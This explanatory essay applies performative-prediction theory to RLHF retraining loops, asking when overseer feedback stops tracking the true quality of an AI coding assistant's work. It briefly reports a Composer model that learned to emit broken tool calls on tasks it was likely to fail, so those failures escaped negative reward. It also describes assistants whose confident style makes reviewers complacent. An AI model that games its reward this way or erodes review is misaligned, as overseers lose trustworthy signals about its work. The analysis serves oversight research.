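# Stable retraining points where overseer feedback no longer tracks true quality

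## What is a stable retraining point, and when is feedback informative?

Developers commonly train an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs, release it, and later retrain it on judgements gathered since the release. The model has influenced these newer judgements, because it determined which outputs people saw, and months of working with it may have changed how closely people check and what they regard as good work. A *stable retraining point* is a model that stays the same when it is retrained on the judgements that follow from its own release. This stability can be harmless, but it is a problem when the judgements have little to do with how good the outputs are, because further retraining will then not improve the outputs.

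### One turn of the loop

A company might use an AI assistant to write changes to its software, with a reviewer who reads each change and approves or rejects it. The reviewer is the *overseer*, and the recorded approvals and rejections are the *feedback*. The *true quality* of a change, q for short, is how good it is by the standard the training ought to serve, regardless of what the overseer thinks. For code, that might mean that the change does its job and breaks nothing else. After some weeks, the assistant's developer collects the feedback, trains a new version to win more approvals, deploys it, and starts collecting feedback again. This is one turn of a *retraining loop*.

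The new version seldom learns from the verdicts directly, because training requires scores for far more outputs than people can read. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer first trains a *reward model* to predict what the overseers would think of an output, then trains the assistant to raise the predicted score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions, with 40 contractors supplying the judgements. Overseers often compare two outputs instead of grading one. For that case, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual formula for the probability that an overseer prefers output i to output j as σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where the r's are the reward model's scores and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number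 into a probability. Lambert also describes RLHF as just one stage of current training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that the comparing and training steps can repeat indefinitely, though most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers deliberately repeated the steps. They trained the best assistant they could, had crowdworkers compare its outputs, mixed the new comparisons with the old, fitted a new reward model, trained a new assistant, and repeated the process. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the loop at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Cursor serves a version of its Composer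 model to users, converts their responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and ships it, as often as every five hours.

### When retraining changes nothing

In such a loop, unlike in ordinary training, the data depend on the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) represent this dependence in *Performative Prediction* with a *distribution map*, D. If a deployed model has parameters θ, D(θ) is the distribution of data that deploying it produces. For the coding assistant, each data point is a code change and a verdict on it, and a new version of the assistant can alter either one.

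It can also change which data points exist. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain trained a code-suggestion model on users' decisions to accept or reject. In simplified form, the reward was 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, so showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. Some of that rise presumably came from better suggestions, but some must have come from holding back doubtful ones, which users then never got to accept or reject. When training Composer, Cursor used to discard any example containing an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command, say). The model learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never earned a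 negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting the broken calls as negative examples.

The simplest kind of retraining is *repeated risk minimisation*. Collect data under the current model, find the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data, deploy them, repeat. (The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on data point z.) A model is *performatively stable*, or a *stable point*, if this procedure hands back the model it started from:

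θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z distributed as D(θ*)

Here θ* both determines the data and fits them best. The formula does not compare θ* with other models on the data that *those* models would have produced. When each model is judged on the data it would produce, the best one is a *performative optimum*, which can be a different model from θ*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the original paper, call echo chambers an apt metaphor for stable points, since the data seen there never challenge the model. They suggest checking for stability by gathering data under the current model, fitting the best model to them, and seeing whether it does any better than the one already deployed.

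An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows repeated retraining converging. A forecaster predicts the flips of a biased coin, and the bias depends partly on the forecast. With squared error as the loss, each retraining replaces the current parameter θ with μ + εθ, where μ is the part of the bias that doesn't depend on the forecast and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the bias. If μ is 0.2, ε is 0.25 and θ starts at zero, successive retrainings give 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and 0.2656. These values approach 0.2/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.267, where retraining no longer changes θ.

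Not every loop behaves so well. The classic condition for convergence involves three quantities:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data move when the model does. If the parameters shift by a distance d, the data distribution shifts by at most εd. (The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the least work it takes to reshape one into the other.)
- *Curvature*, γ, is the least rate at which the loss bends upward around its lowest point. Mathematicians call a loss with positive γ strongly convex.
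- *Smoothness*, s, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

If two versions of the assistant differ by d, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most sεd. Because the loss bends upward at a rate of at least γ, the two best fits lie within sεd/γ of each other. If sε/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two versions closer together, and retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. This condition is equivalent to **ε < γ/s**, which means the data's sensitivity to the model must be below the loss's curvature divided by its smoothness. Convergence is also faster when sε/γ is smaller. Ten rounds cut the distance to the stable point to about a thousandth of its starting value when sε/γ is 0.5, but only to about a third when it is 0.9.

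Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these assumptions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining flips between 0 and 1 forever. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that just past the threshold, finding a stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which has no known efficient method. Stability is still possible under strong influence. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) showed that a developer who picks at random among the successive models of a suitable learning algorithm gets a stable mixture, with no assumption about how people respond. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proved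 that retraining converges under strong influence if it includes a large enough penalty on the size of predictions.

The definition of a stable point carries over to a coding assistant with some stretching. RLHF fits a reward model and then trains against it, so it does not minimise a single loss, but one can treat a whole round of retraining as a map from the deployed model to the next one and look for a model that the map sends to itself. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, apply performative stability to a language-model system of this general kind, a router whose choices determine which responses enter its own training data. They also track how sampling errors from earlier rounds carry into later ones. A real loop has such errors because it works from finite data, so it will at best hover near a stable point. The convergence guarantee does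 not carry over, because the loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex and there is therefore no γ to put into the condition.

The basic distribution map also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. That assumption fails if a reviewer grows lax over months while the assistant stays the same. One can read D(θ) as the data that arrive once the reviewer's habits have settled, or use versions of the theory in which the data depend on the whole history of deployments (Farina and Perdomo cover that case). Either way, a loop that looks settled after a week may still be drifting.

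### Stability, prediction and quality

The definition of a stable point does not include true quality. Three claims about a retraining loop are easy to confuse, though each can hold without the other two: that the loop is stable, that its model predicts the feedback well, and that the feedback tracks true quality.

If the reviewer approves changes by tossing a coin, even the best prediction is right only half the time. Retraining cannot improve on that, so the loop is stable even though its predictions are poor and its feedback is uninformative. In the flip-flopping example above, each new model fits its training data perfectly, yet the loop never settles. Early in a well-run loop, careful reviewers may track quality closely while the assistant is still changing a great deal and the reward model is crude.

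Measured accuracy is therefore an ambiguous sign. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, the final reward model agreed with crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on outputs from the earliest models, 70% on outputs pre-selected for high scores, and 67% on outputs from models already trained in the loop. The researchers' explanation, that better outputs are harder to tell apart, is plausible. But the same decline would appear if crowdworkers had started guessing on close calls.

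Feedback can also diverge from quality without a model's influence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) places annotators' responses on a spectrum from no signal, where someone answers without holding any opinion, to a genuine preference. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

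For some judgements, there is arguably no true quality beyond what the overseers decide. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, annotators who provide evidence about some independent fact, and annotators who have the authority to decide what the system should do. A reviewer can be wrong about whether a code change contains a bug, because that is a question of evidence. But the reviewer may have the authority to decide whether the change's style suits the team, in which case the verdict can hardly differ from the standard. Feedback's failure to track true quality is therefore mostly a concern for questions of evidence, or for cases where overseers apply a standard on the designers' behalf.

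### How much a verdict reveals

Feedback is *informative* in one sense if it separates good outputs from bad ones now, and in another if it would respond to a change in quality. Some arithmetic shows why both senses are needed.

Suppose 80% of the assistant's changes are good. A careful reviewer approves 95% of the good changes and 30% of the bad ones, for an overall approval rate of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82%. A complacent reviewer, who checks less because the assistant is usually right, approves 99% of the good changes and 90% of the bad ones, for an overall rate of about 97%. The assistant's code is equally good in both cases, so the higher approval rate only looks like progress, while the share of all changes that are bad but approved triples from 6% to 18%.

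*Mutual information* measures what each verdict is worth: it is the average amount, in bits, by which learning the verdict reduces one's uncertainty about whether the change is good. To compute it, take the uncertainty in the verdicts overall and subtract the uncertainty that remains once quality is known. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). So:

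Careful: H(0.82) − [0.8 × H(0.95) + 0.2 × H(0.30)] = 0.680 − 0.405 ≈ 0.27 bits

Complacent: H(0.972) − [0.8 × H(0.99) + 0.2 × H(0.90)] = 0.184 − 0.158 ≈ 0.03 bits

Knowing for certain whether a change is good would provide H(0.8), or 0.72 bits, of information per change. The careful reviewer's verdicts provide 38% of that, and the complacent reviewer's provide under 4%. An approval from the complacent reviewer raises the chance that a change is good from 80% to only 81.5%.

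The complacent reviewer's verdicts are still easier to predict. A reward model that ignored the code and always predicted approval would be right 97% of the time. Even a reward model with perfect knowledge of quality would predict the careful reviewer's verdicts correctly at most 90% of the time, if those verdicts depended on nothing else.

Mutual information depends on how much quality varies, so it can be low even when the reviewer is careful. If the assistant improves until 98% of its changes are good, the careful reviewer's verdicts also fall to about 0.04 bits each, because quality barely varies. The second sense of "informative" distinguishes this healthy case. The last column of the table shows how the approval rate changes if the share of good changes drops by 20 percentage points.

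| Reviewer | Good changes | Approval rate | Bits per verdict | Fall in approval rate after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 82% | 0.27 | 13 points |
| Complacent | 80% | 97% | 0.03 | 2 points |
| Careful | 98% | 94% | 0.04 | 13 points |

The opposite combination occurs as well. In Lambert's formula for comparisons, adding the same constant to every score leaves every preference probability unchanged. Overseers who compare two outputs of the same assistant could therefore pick the better one reliably, and a uniform decline in quality would still leave no trace in their choices. Their feedback separates good from bad and yet would not register the whole lot getting worse. (Comparing against a fixed older version would fix this.)

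A developer can make up for weak verdicts by collecting more of them if the complacent reviewer's lapses are random. Each verdict carries about a tenth of the information, so about ten times as many are needed, and a busy coding tool collects plenty. But if the 10% of bad changes that the reviewer still rejects are the ones that visibly crash, while quiet bugs always pass, then even a million verdicts will contain no information about the quiet bugs.

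An *uninformative stable point* is a stable point where the feedback is barely informative in either sense. For example, with the complacent reviewer, the reward model learns that nearly everything earns approval, so it gives nearly everything the same score. The next round of training then has almost no effect, even though one change in five is still bad.

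## Does a settled loop mean a good model?

A model that retraining no longer changes is nearly as good as this kind of training can make it, provided that deployment affects the data only slightly and "good" means predicting the data well. If deployment affects the data more strongly, the model can be the worst possible by that same measure. And when the data are an overseer's verdicts, predicting them well may have little to do with quality, however weakly deployment affects them.

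### Stable models and optimal models

The usual yardstick for a model that affects its own data is its *performative risk*, the average loss on the data that the model itself produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z distributed as D(θ)

A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk. Since θ appears twice in the formula, there are two ways to lower the risk, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better. Steering means deploying a model that changes the data so that they are easier to fit. Retraining lowers risk only through learning, because the data stay fixed during the search for the best model.

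The coin whose bias depends on the forecast shows the difference. In Perdomo and colleagues' full version of that example, each flip has a label x, either +1 or −1. The forecast chance of heads is ½ + θx, and the actual chance is ½ + (μ + εθ)x. With μ at 0.2 and ε at 0.25, retraining settles at θ ≈ 0.267. When x is +1, this forecaster predicts a 77% chance of heads, and 77% of flips come up heads. The average squared error is 0.179.

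The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4. When x is +1, this forecaster predicts heads with probability 90%, but only 80% of flips come up heads. Its average squared error, 0.170, is still lower than the stable forecaster's, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The optimum isn't stable. A developer who retrained on its data would correct the 90% to 80%, and further rounds would lead back to the stable point, 0.267.

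A developer can check for stability using data from one deployed model. Checking for optimality is much harder. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that it means comparing the model with every alternative, each on the data that the alternative would produce. A developer can't get those data without deploying the alternatives or having a good theory of how people would respond to them. So in practice a developer will usually know that a loop has settled but not how much better another model would have done.

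### The reassuring case

If influence is weak, the developer doesn't lose much by settling. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between any stable point and any performative optimum is at most

**2Lε/γ**

As in the condition for convergence, ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model and γ is the curvature of the loss. L is the most that a model's loss on a data point can change per unit of distance the point moves. The distance between models is the distance between their parameters.

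The proof is short. Let d be the distance between a stable point and an optimum.

1. On the stable point's data, the stable point has the lowest loss of any model. Because the loss bends upward at a rate of at least γ, the optimum's loss on those same data is higher by at least γd²/2.
2. On its own data, the optimum does at least as well as the stable point does on its own. So the optimum's loss must fall by at least γd²/2 when the data change from the stable point's to the optimum's.
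3. The two sets of data differ by at most εd, so this change can alter the loss by at most Lεd.

Therefore γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which rearranges to d ≤ 2Lε/γ. In the coin example, γ is 2. L is 1, because flipping an outcome from tails to heads moves it by one unit and changes the squared error by at most 1. The bound is 0.25, and the actual distance between 0.267 and 0.4 is about 0.13. If ε were 0.05, the bound would be 0.05 and the actual distance about 0.01.

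This is a reason to want stability, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* cites it as one ground for treating performative stability as a meaningful target for language-model systems that learn from data they helped to create. But the bound needs a finite ε and a positive γ, and RLHF may not meet either condition. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) considers the stability of the reward model. The reward model's data are the outputs of an assistant trained against it, and a small change in the reward model can produce a very different assistant. So there is in general no limit on how much the data can change when the reward model changes slightly, and neither the guarantee of convergence nor the closeness bound applies.

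When a loss doesn't curve enough by itself, Perdomo and colleagues suggest penalising large parameters, which adds curvature and raises γ. But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty large enough to force convergence may eliminate the stable points worth finding.

### Retraining towards the worst model

The bound also becomes useless well before retraining stops converging. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem whose only stable point is the worst model available. In one dimension, deploying θ always produces the single data point z = εθ, and the loss is

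ℓ(z; θ) = −sθz + γθ²/2

where s is the smoothness from the convergence condition. The first term rewards a model for having the same sign as the data, and the second penalises large models. Lower is better, and the loss can be negative. Substituting z = εθ gives the performative risk:

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εs)θ²

Retraining holds z at the value the current model produced, and the best fit to that z is sz/γ. So each round multiplies θ by sε/γ. If ε is below the convergence threshold, γ/s, then θ shrinks to zero, which is a stable point. But if ε is above *half* the threshold, the bracket in the formula for PR is negative, so zero has the highest performative risk of any model.

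For example, let γ = s = 1, so that the threshold is 1, and let θ range from −10 to 10. Take ε = 0.75 and start from θ = 8, which puts the data point at z = 6 and gives a loss of −16. Retraining on that data picks θ = 6, which looks like an improvement because it lowers the loss to −18. But deploying θ = 6 moves the data point to 4.5, and the loss rises to −9. The next round replaces 6 with 4.5, again an apparent improvement, and the loss after deployment rises to about −5. This continues until the loop settles at θ = 0, where the loss is zero. Deploying a model at either end of the range would have given a loss of −25.

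The outcome depends on ε in an odd way:

| Sensitivity ε | Where retraining from θ = 8 ends | Loss there | Best possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| 1.2 | 10 | −70 | −70 |

In the first row, the stable point is also the optimum. In the second, retraining converges just as reliably, but to the worst model. In the third, influence is too strong for the convergence theorem to apply, and retraining moves away from zero until it reaches the end of the range, which happens to be optimal. This is not a reason to favor strong influence, but it does show that proving convergence is separate from getting a good result.

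The example is consistent with the closeness bound. When θ can be as large as 10, L is 10, so the bound for ε = 0.75 is 15. Every model in the range is within 10 of zero, so the bound excludes none of them. Miller and colleagues note that widening the range makes the gap in loss arbitrarily large.

They also found that below the halfway mark, where ε is less than γ/(2s), the performative risk is bowl-shaped if the data shift in a suitably regular way as the model changes. A developer can then find the optimum by deploying slightly different models and following the improvement. For some kinds of shift, the risk is bowl-shaped at any strength of influence. In either case, the developer has to experiment with deployments or model how people respond, because retraining until nothing changes won't find the optimum.

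### A forecaster that the data cannot expose

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reached a similar conclusion with squared error and a yes-or-no event. This helps answer the objection that the loss in this example is peculiar because nobody scores forecasts that way.

Suppose a published forecast p affects the event it predicts. If p is one half or less, the event happens with probability p + 0.01. If p is more than one half, it happens with probability p − 0.01. The forecast has an enormous influence even though the shift is only 0.01, because the forecast almost entirely determines the probability. The shift only ensures that no forecast is exactly right. Even a forecast of 0.5 leads to a probability of 0.51.

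Now suppose a forecaster picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it, such as 0.5001. The event then happens with probability 0.51 half the time and 0.4901 the other half. Its average probability is 0.50005, which is also the average forecast.

This forecaster passes demanding tests of *calibration*, which requires that events forecast at 70%, for example, happen about 70% of the time. Perdomo considers tests that weight each error (outcome minus forecast) by a function of the forecast and check that the weighted average is near zero. If the weight varies continuously with the forecast, 0.5 and 0.5001 get almost the same weight, so their errors of +0.01 and −0.01 nearly cancel. As the second forecast approaches 0.5, the result of every such test approaches zero. A test that separated the two forecasts exactly would detect the errors, but each is only 0.01, so correcting them would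 hardly help.

The forecaster is still about as bad as possible. The event is practically a fair coin flip, so the squared error is about 0.25. That equals the variance of the outcomes, so the forecasts explain none of it. Always forecasting 0 would make the event happen only 1% of the time and give a squared error of 0.01. Always forecasting 1 would do equally well.

Yet the developer cannot discover this from the records, which contain forecasts of about one half followed by outcomes that look like coin flips. To evaluate "always forecast 0", the developer would naturally apply it to those records, where half of the events happened, and get a squared error of 0.5, twice the current forecaster's. If the developer had deployed "always forecast 0", its error would have been 0.01. Collecting more data from the current forecaster would not reveal this, and would only make the developer more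 confident that the alternative is worse.

Perdomo proved that this link between calibration and stability is general. For yes-or-no events and squared error, a forecaster who passes a suitable set of calibration tests is stable. The outcomes behave as if they were drawn from the forecasts, so an observer might think the forecaster is simply reporting the odds and has no influence on the outcomes.

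Even a developer who finds the optimum in the example faces another problem, because accuracy, including accuracy after deployment, does not measure whether the results are good. Suppose the event is a student's graduation. If the model always forecasts 1, 99% of students graduate, and if it always forecasts 0, 1% do. Both forecasts have the same squared error, so performative risk gives no reason to prefer either.

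*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows how a medical model can harm patients and still look accurate. Suppose a model predicts that patients with a certain kind of tumour will do badly, so doctors withhold a burdensome treatment that would have helped. The patients then do badly, and the prediction appears correct. The paper characterises a set of models that harm a group of patients when deployed but still rank patients correctly by risk. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed the distribution of outcomes.

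### How easily loops settle

A developer can reach stability in a loose sense almost anywhere, so reaching it is weak evidence that the training was good. The relevant idea is *regret*. Suppose a learning algorithm produces a sequence of T models, and each is evaluated on the data that result from its own deployment. The regret is the total loss of these models minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round goes to zero as T grows, however the data change in response to the models.

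Farina and Perdomo use this property to get a stable mixture, in which the developer picks at random among the T models. Low average regret means that no fixed alternative would have done noticeably better on the data the models jointly produced. That is the definition of a stable mixture, apart from sampling noise, which averages out. The result holds even if the distribution map jumps, as it often does in practice. For example, if a school offers extra help to every student whose forecast falls below a cutoff, a tiny change in the forecast can change a student's prospects a good deal.

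Regret compares models on the same data, so, like stability, it doesn't account for how a different model would have changed the data. In the earlier loop where the outcome is always the one the model forecasts as less likely, retraining on the latest data makes the forecast flip between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo show that retraining on *all* the data so far brings the forecasts close to one half. One half is the performative optimum in that loop but the worst forecast in the loop with the 0.01 shift. Both loops produce forecasts of about one half, evenly split outcomes and a squared error of about 0.25, so their records look the same to anyone who can't tell 0.5 from 0.5001.

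Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, later reduced the number of deployments this takes. For convex losses, the number their method needs grows roughly as the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision, so doubling the precision adds a fixed number of deployments. That is a large saving for a small model, but a language model with billions of parameters would still need impractically many. They also showed that if sε/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives a single stable model.

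Finding a single stable model may be harder under stronger influence. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Anagnostides and colleagues compared this problem to finding a Nash equilibrium, based on a proof that it is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be very hard to find. These problems are usually pictured as a vast network of one-way paths, in which every junction has at most one way in and one way out. Given the start of one path, there must be another endpoint, but following the path to it could take an astronomical number of steps. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it, so an efficient method for finding stable points would also solve every other problem in PPAD efficiently. The best-known PPAD-complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies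 from which no player gains by deviating alone.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved this hardness even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model. They also showed that any method that works by repeatedly finding the best fit to a deployed model's data can need exponentially many such fits. Both are worst-case results, so a particular loop may still settle quickly.

These results make a settled loop poor evidence that the model is good. A developer who randomises over models can always get a stable mixture, while one who insists on a single model may fail to find a stable one for reasons unrelated to its quality. Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions on the distribution map would make stable points optimal.

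### An overseer who approves everything

None of these papers draws the conclusion that matters most for oversight, so the rest of the argument goes beyond them. In all the theorems, the loss measures how well a model fits the data. When the data are verdicts, a reward model's loss measures how well it predicts those verdicts. True quality affects the loss only to the extent that the verdicts depend on it.

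If a reviewer approves every code change, a reward model that always predicts approval has zero loss. It is stable because no model could have a lower loss on these data, and performatively optimal because no model could have a lower loss on any other data either. Both are true whether the assistant's code is excellent or all of it is broken.

Aiming for the optimum instead of a stable point doesn't help with this reviewer. The reviewer gives the same verdicts whatever the developer deploys, so there is no gap between stability and optimality, unlike in the counterexamples above. The closeness bound doesn't help either. It is most reassuring when the deployed model has little influence on the verdicts, and here the model has none, yet the verdicts are worthless.

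Aiming for the optimum can even make things worse if the reviewer's habits depend on the assistant. In the earlier example, the careful reviewer approved 82% of changes, and the complacent one approved 97% of equally good changes. Suppose two assistants write equally good code, but one has a confident style that makes reviewers complacent. The complacent reviewer's verdicts are easier to predict. A reward model that ignores the code has an average squared error of only 0.027 on them, while even a model given each change's true quality has an error of 0.08 on the careful reviewer's verdicts. A developer who chose by performative risk would therefore choose the assistant that makes reviewers complacent.

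Ordinary retraining doesn't make that comparison, because it never estimates how predictable verdicts would be under a different assistant. So fitting the reward model gives the developer no direct push towards complacent reviewers and no push away from them.

Developers train the assistant to win approval, and predicting approval is only a means to that end. The theory can accommodate this goal. Perdomo notes that a loss can reward an outcome directly, such as a loss of −y, where y is 1 if the outcome occurs. If y is approval, the performative optimum is the assistant with the highest approval rate once reviewers have adapted to it. The complacent reviewer approves more changes, so the preference for complacency remains. The reviewer who approves everything gives every assistant a perfect score, so training provides no incentive to improve the code.

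*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* observes that a stable reward model would not be over-optimised, because it would still perform optimally on the outputs of the assistant trained against it. That would be a good sign about the outputs if the reviewer's verdicts were reliable, but if the reviewer approves everything, it shows only that the reward model predicts the reviewer well.

Real reviewers reject some changes. If a reviewer rejects only those that visibly crash, the reward model will learn to give crashes low scores, and the assistant will learn to avoid them. Training then improves only the aspects of quality that affect the reviewer's verdicts, and does not reduce bugs that cause no visible crash. To address those bugs too, a developer would have to replace approval with true quality in the loss. But that requires someone to measure true quality, and the reviewer's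 verdicts are the only measurements in this loop.

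## How much of true quality survives in feedback the model has shaped?

Few reviewers approve everything, so real feedback usually holds some information about quality, mixed with the deployed model's influence. Hardt makes the strongest case that repeated retraining recovers this information rather than amplifying the model's influence until it is lost. Under certain assumptions, retraining recovers the ranking of outputs by quality, even if the model influences the feedback far more than quality does.

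### A linear model of feedback

Suppose the company's review tool displays a predicted score beside each code change, and the reviewer then gives the change a score of their own. Hardt assumes that the reviewer's score is, on average,

aq + bf

where q is the true quality of the change, f is the deployed model's prediction, and a and b are the weights of the two. Hardt calls q the *stable signal*, meaning a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. Hardt's own example is watch time on a video platform. Better videos hold people longer, but so do videos with a high predicted watch time, because the platform displays them more prominently. It is safe to assume that b is above zero for human judgements too: in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, people who saw a language model's suggested labels shifted their own towards them.

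Retraining by squared error predicts, for each change, the average score that the change receives. So the next model's prediction is

fₜ₊₁ = aq + bfₜ

Setting fₜ₊₁ equal to fₜ gives the stable point:

f = aq/(1 − b)

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by b. If b is between 0 and 1, the distance shrinks toward zero, every change's score approaches the same multiple of its quality, and the final ranking is exactly right. This happens because reviewers add a little information about quality in every round, while an error in the first model lasts only to the extent that they repeat it. If display ranking accounts for 90% of a click and quality for 10%, then a is 0.1, b is 0.9, and the loop settles at q.

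The result also covers plain approvals and rejections, provided that aq + bf equals the log-odds of approval (the logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of rejection). Retraining with the standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes then follows the same formula.

### Why strong influence need not win

The older convergence condition requires weak influence, which in this model means b < 1. Farina and Perdomo call such restrictions "patently false in practice", so what happens when b is larger matters.

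If a is 0.1 and b is 1.5, each round multiplies the starting error by 1.5, and scores grow without limit. The formula for the stable point still has a solution, −0.2q, but it ranks the changes backwards, and retraining moves away from it.

Hardt's remedy is to add a penalty, δf², to the loss. Minimising (f − y)² + δf², where y is the reviewer's score, means predicting the average score divided by 1 + δ. So the update and its stable point become

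fₜ₊₁ = (aq + bfₜ)/(1 + δ) and f = aq/(1 + δ − b)

With δ = 1, each round multiplies the error by 0.75 instead of 1.5, and the loop settles at 0.2q. These scores are small but in the right order. Any penalty above b − 1 makes the loop settle with the scores in the right order, however small a is, as long as a isn't zero. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty limits how much each round's scores depend on the previous round's.

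A developer who only needs a ranking can instead rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proved that the rescaled predictions converge to the direction of q for any a > 0 and b ≥ 0, unless the first model is the exact reverse of q. Each round multiplies the remaining error, measured as the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and q, by at most b/(a + b).

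One of Hardt's assumptions is that every kind of output keeps appearing after deployment. It doesn't matter if deployment changes how often each kind appears, because the best prediction for one output doesn't depend on how common the others are. But if one kind disappears, as doubtful code suggestions did at Cursor, retraining has no data to correct the model's mistakes about it.

### Two loops with the same stable point

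Suppose loop A has a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, while loop B has a = 0.02 and b = 0.97. Both settle at 0.667q, since 0.2/0.3 and 0.02/0.03 are equal. Judged only by their stable points, the loops look equally good.

Loop A gets there much faster than loop B. After ten rounds, 3% of the starting error is left in loop A and 74% in loop B. Loop B needs about 117 rounds to get as close as loop A gets in ten, and by then the software, the reviewers and the standard of good work may all have changed.

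A penalty speeds this up. With δ = 1, loop B's starting error falls below 0.1% in ten rounds, and the loop settles at 0.019q. With unlimited data, this would be a complete fix.

Each round also adds sampling error, because the developer averages a limited number of reviews. If these errors are independent across rounds and have standard deviation s, the predictions keep fluctuating around the stable point with a standard deviation of s/√(1 − b²), which is 1.4s in loop A and 4.1s in loop B. If s is 0.05, the standard deviation in loop B is about 0.2. The stable scores of two changes with qualities of 0.6 and 0.4 differ by only 0.13, so loop B would often put them in the wrong order.

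Here the penalty makes things worse. A loop with a high b effectively averages over many past rounds, and a penalty discards that history. With δ = 1, loop B's noise falls to 0.57s, but its signal falls much further, so the signal-to-noise ratio is almost five times lower. Restoring it would take about 23 times as many reviews per round. A developer with a weak signal therefore has to choose between converging quickly and keeping the number of reviews small. Hardt's results for training on one example at a time include a related limit. With a fixed step size, they guarantee only that the model ends up near the stable point, on average.

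### A lasting bias is also a stable signal

The theorems concern whatever part of the feedback doesn't depend on the model. A reviewer's fixed prejudice fits that description as well as quality does, so the stable signal need not be quality.

Let c be a bias of this kind, so that the average score is aq + bf + c. The stable point is then

f = (aq + c)/(1 − b)

Suppose reviewers add 0.01 to the score of any change with a fluent description. The bottom two rows of the table compare a fluently described change of quality 0.4 with a plainly described change of quality 0.6.

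| | Loop A (a = 0.2, b = 0.7) | Loop B (a = 0.02, b = 0.97) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable score without bias | 0.667q | 0.667q |
| Starting error left after ten rounds | 3% | 74% |
| Fluent change, quality 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Plain change, quality 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Loop B ranks the worse change higher because its ratio c/a, the amount of quality that a reviewer would trade for fluency, is 0.5, compared with 0.05 in loop A. In loop B, fluency therefore outweighs any quality difference smaller than half the scale. The high b doesn't affect the order, because 1 − b divides both scores alike.

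The high b does make the problem harder to notice. In a single round of loop B, quality and fluency together favour the fluent change by 0.006, which few people would spot in reviewers' scores. Over many rounds, the loop multiplies that difference by 33, to 0.2.

Hardt's remedies (penalties, rescaling and extra data) don't help, because they all recover aq + c, which still combines quality with bias. Estimating b from successive rounds doesn't help either, because it separates the model's influence from the rest of the feedback but can't separate quality from bias.

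There is good evidence that biases like c exist, though they don't all come from the overseers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 human comparisons from a dataset behind many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These figures don't prove bias, since the formatted answers may have been better.

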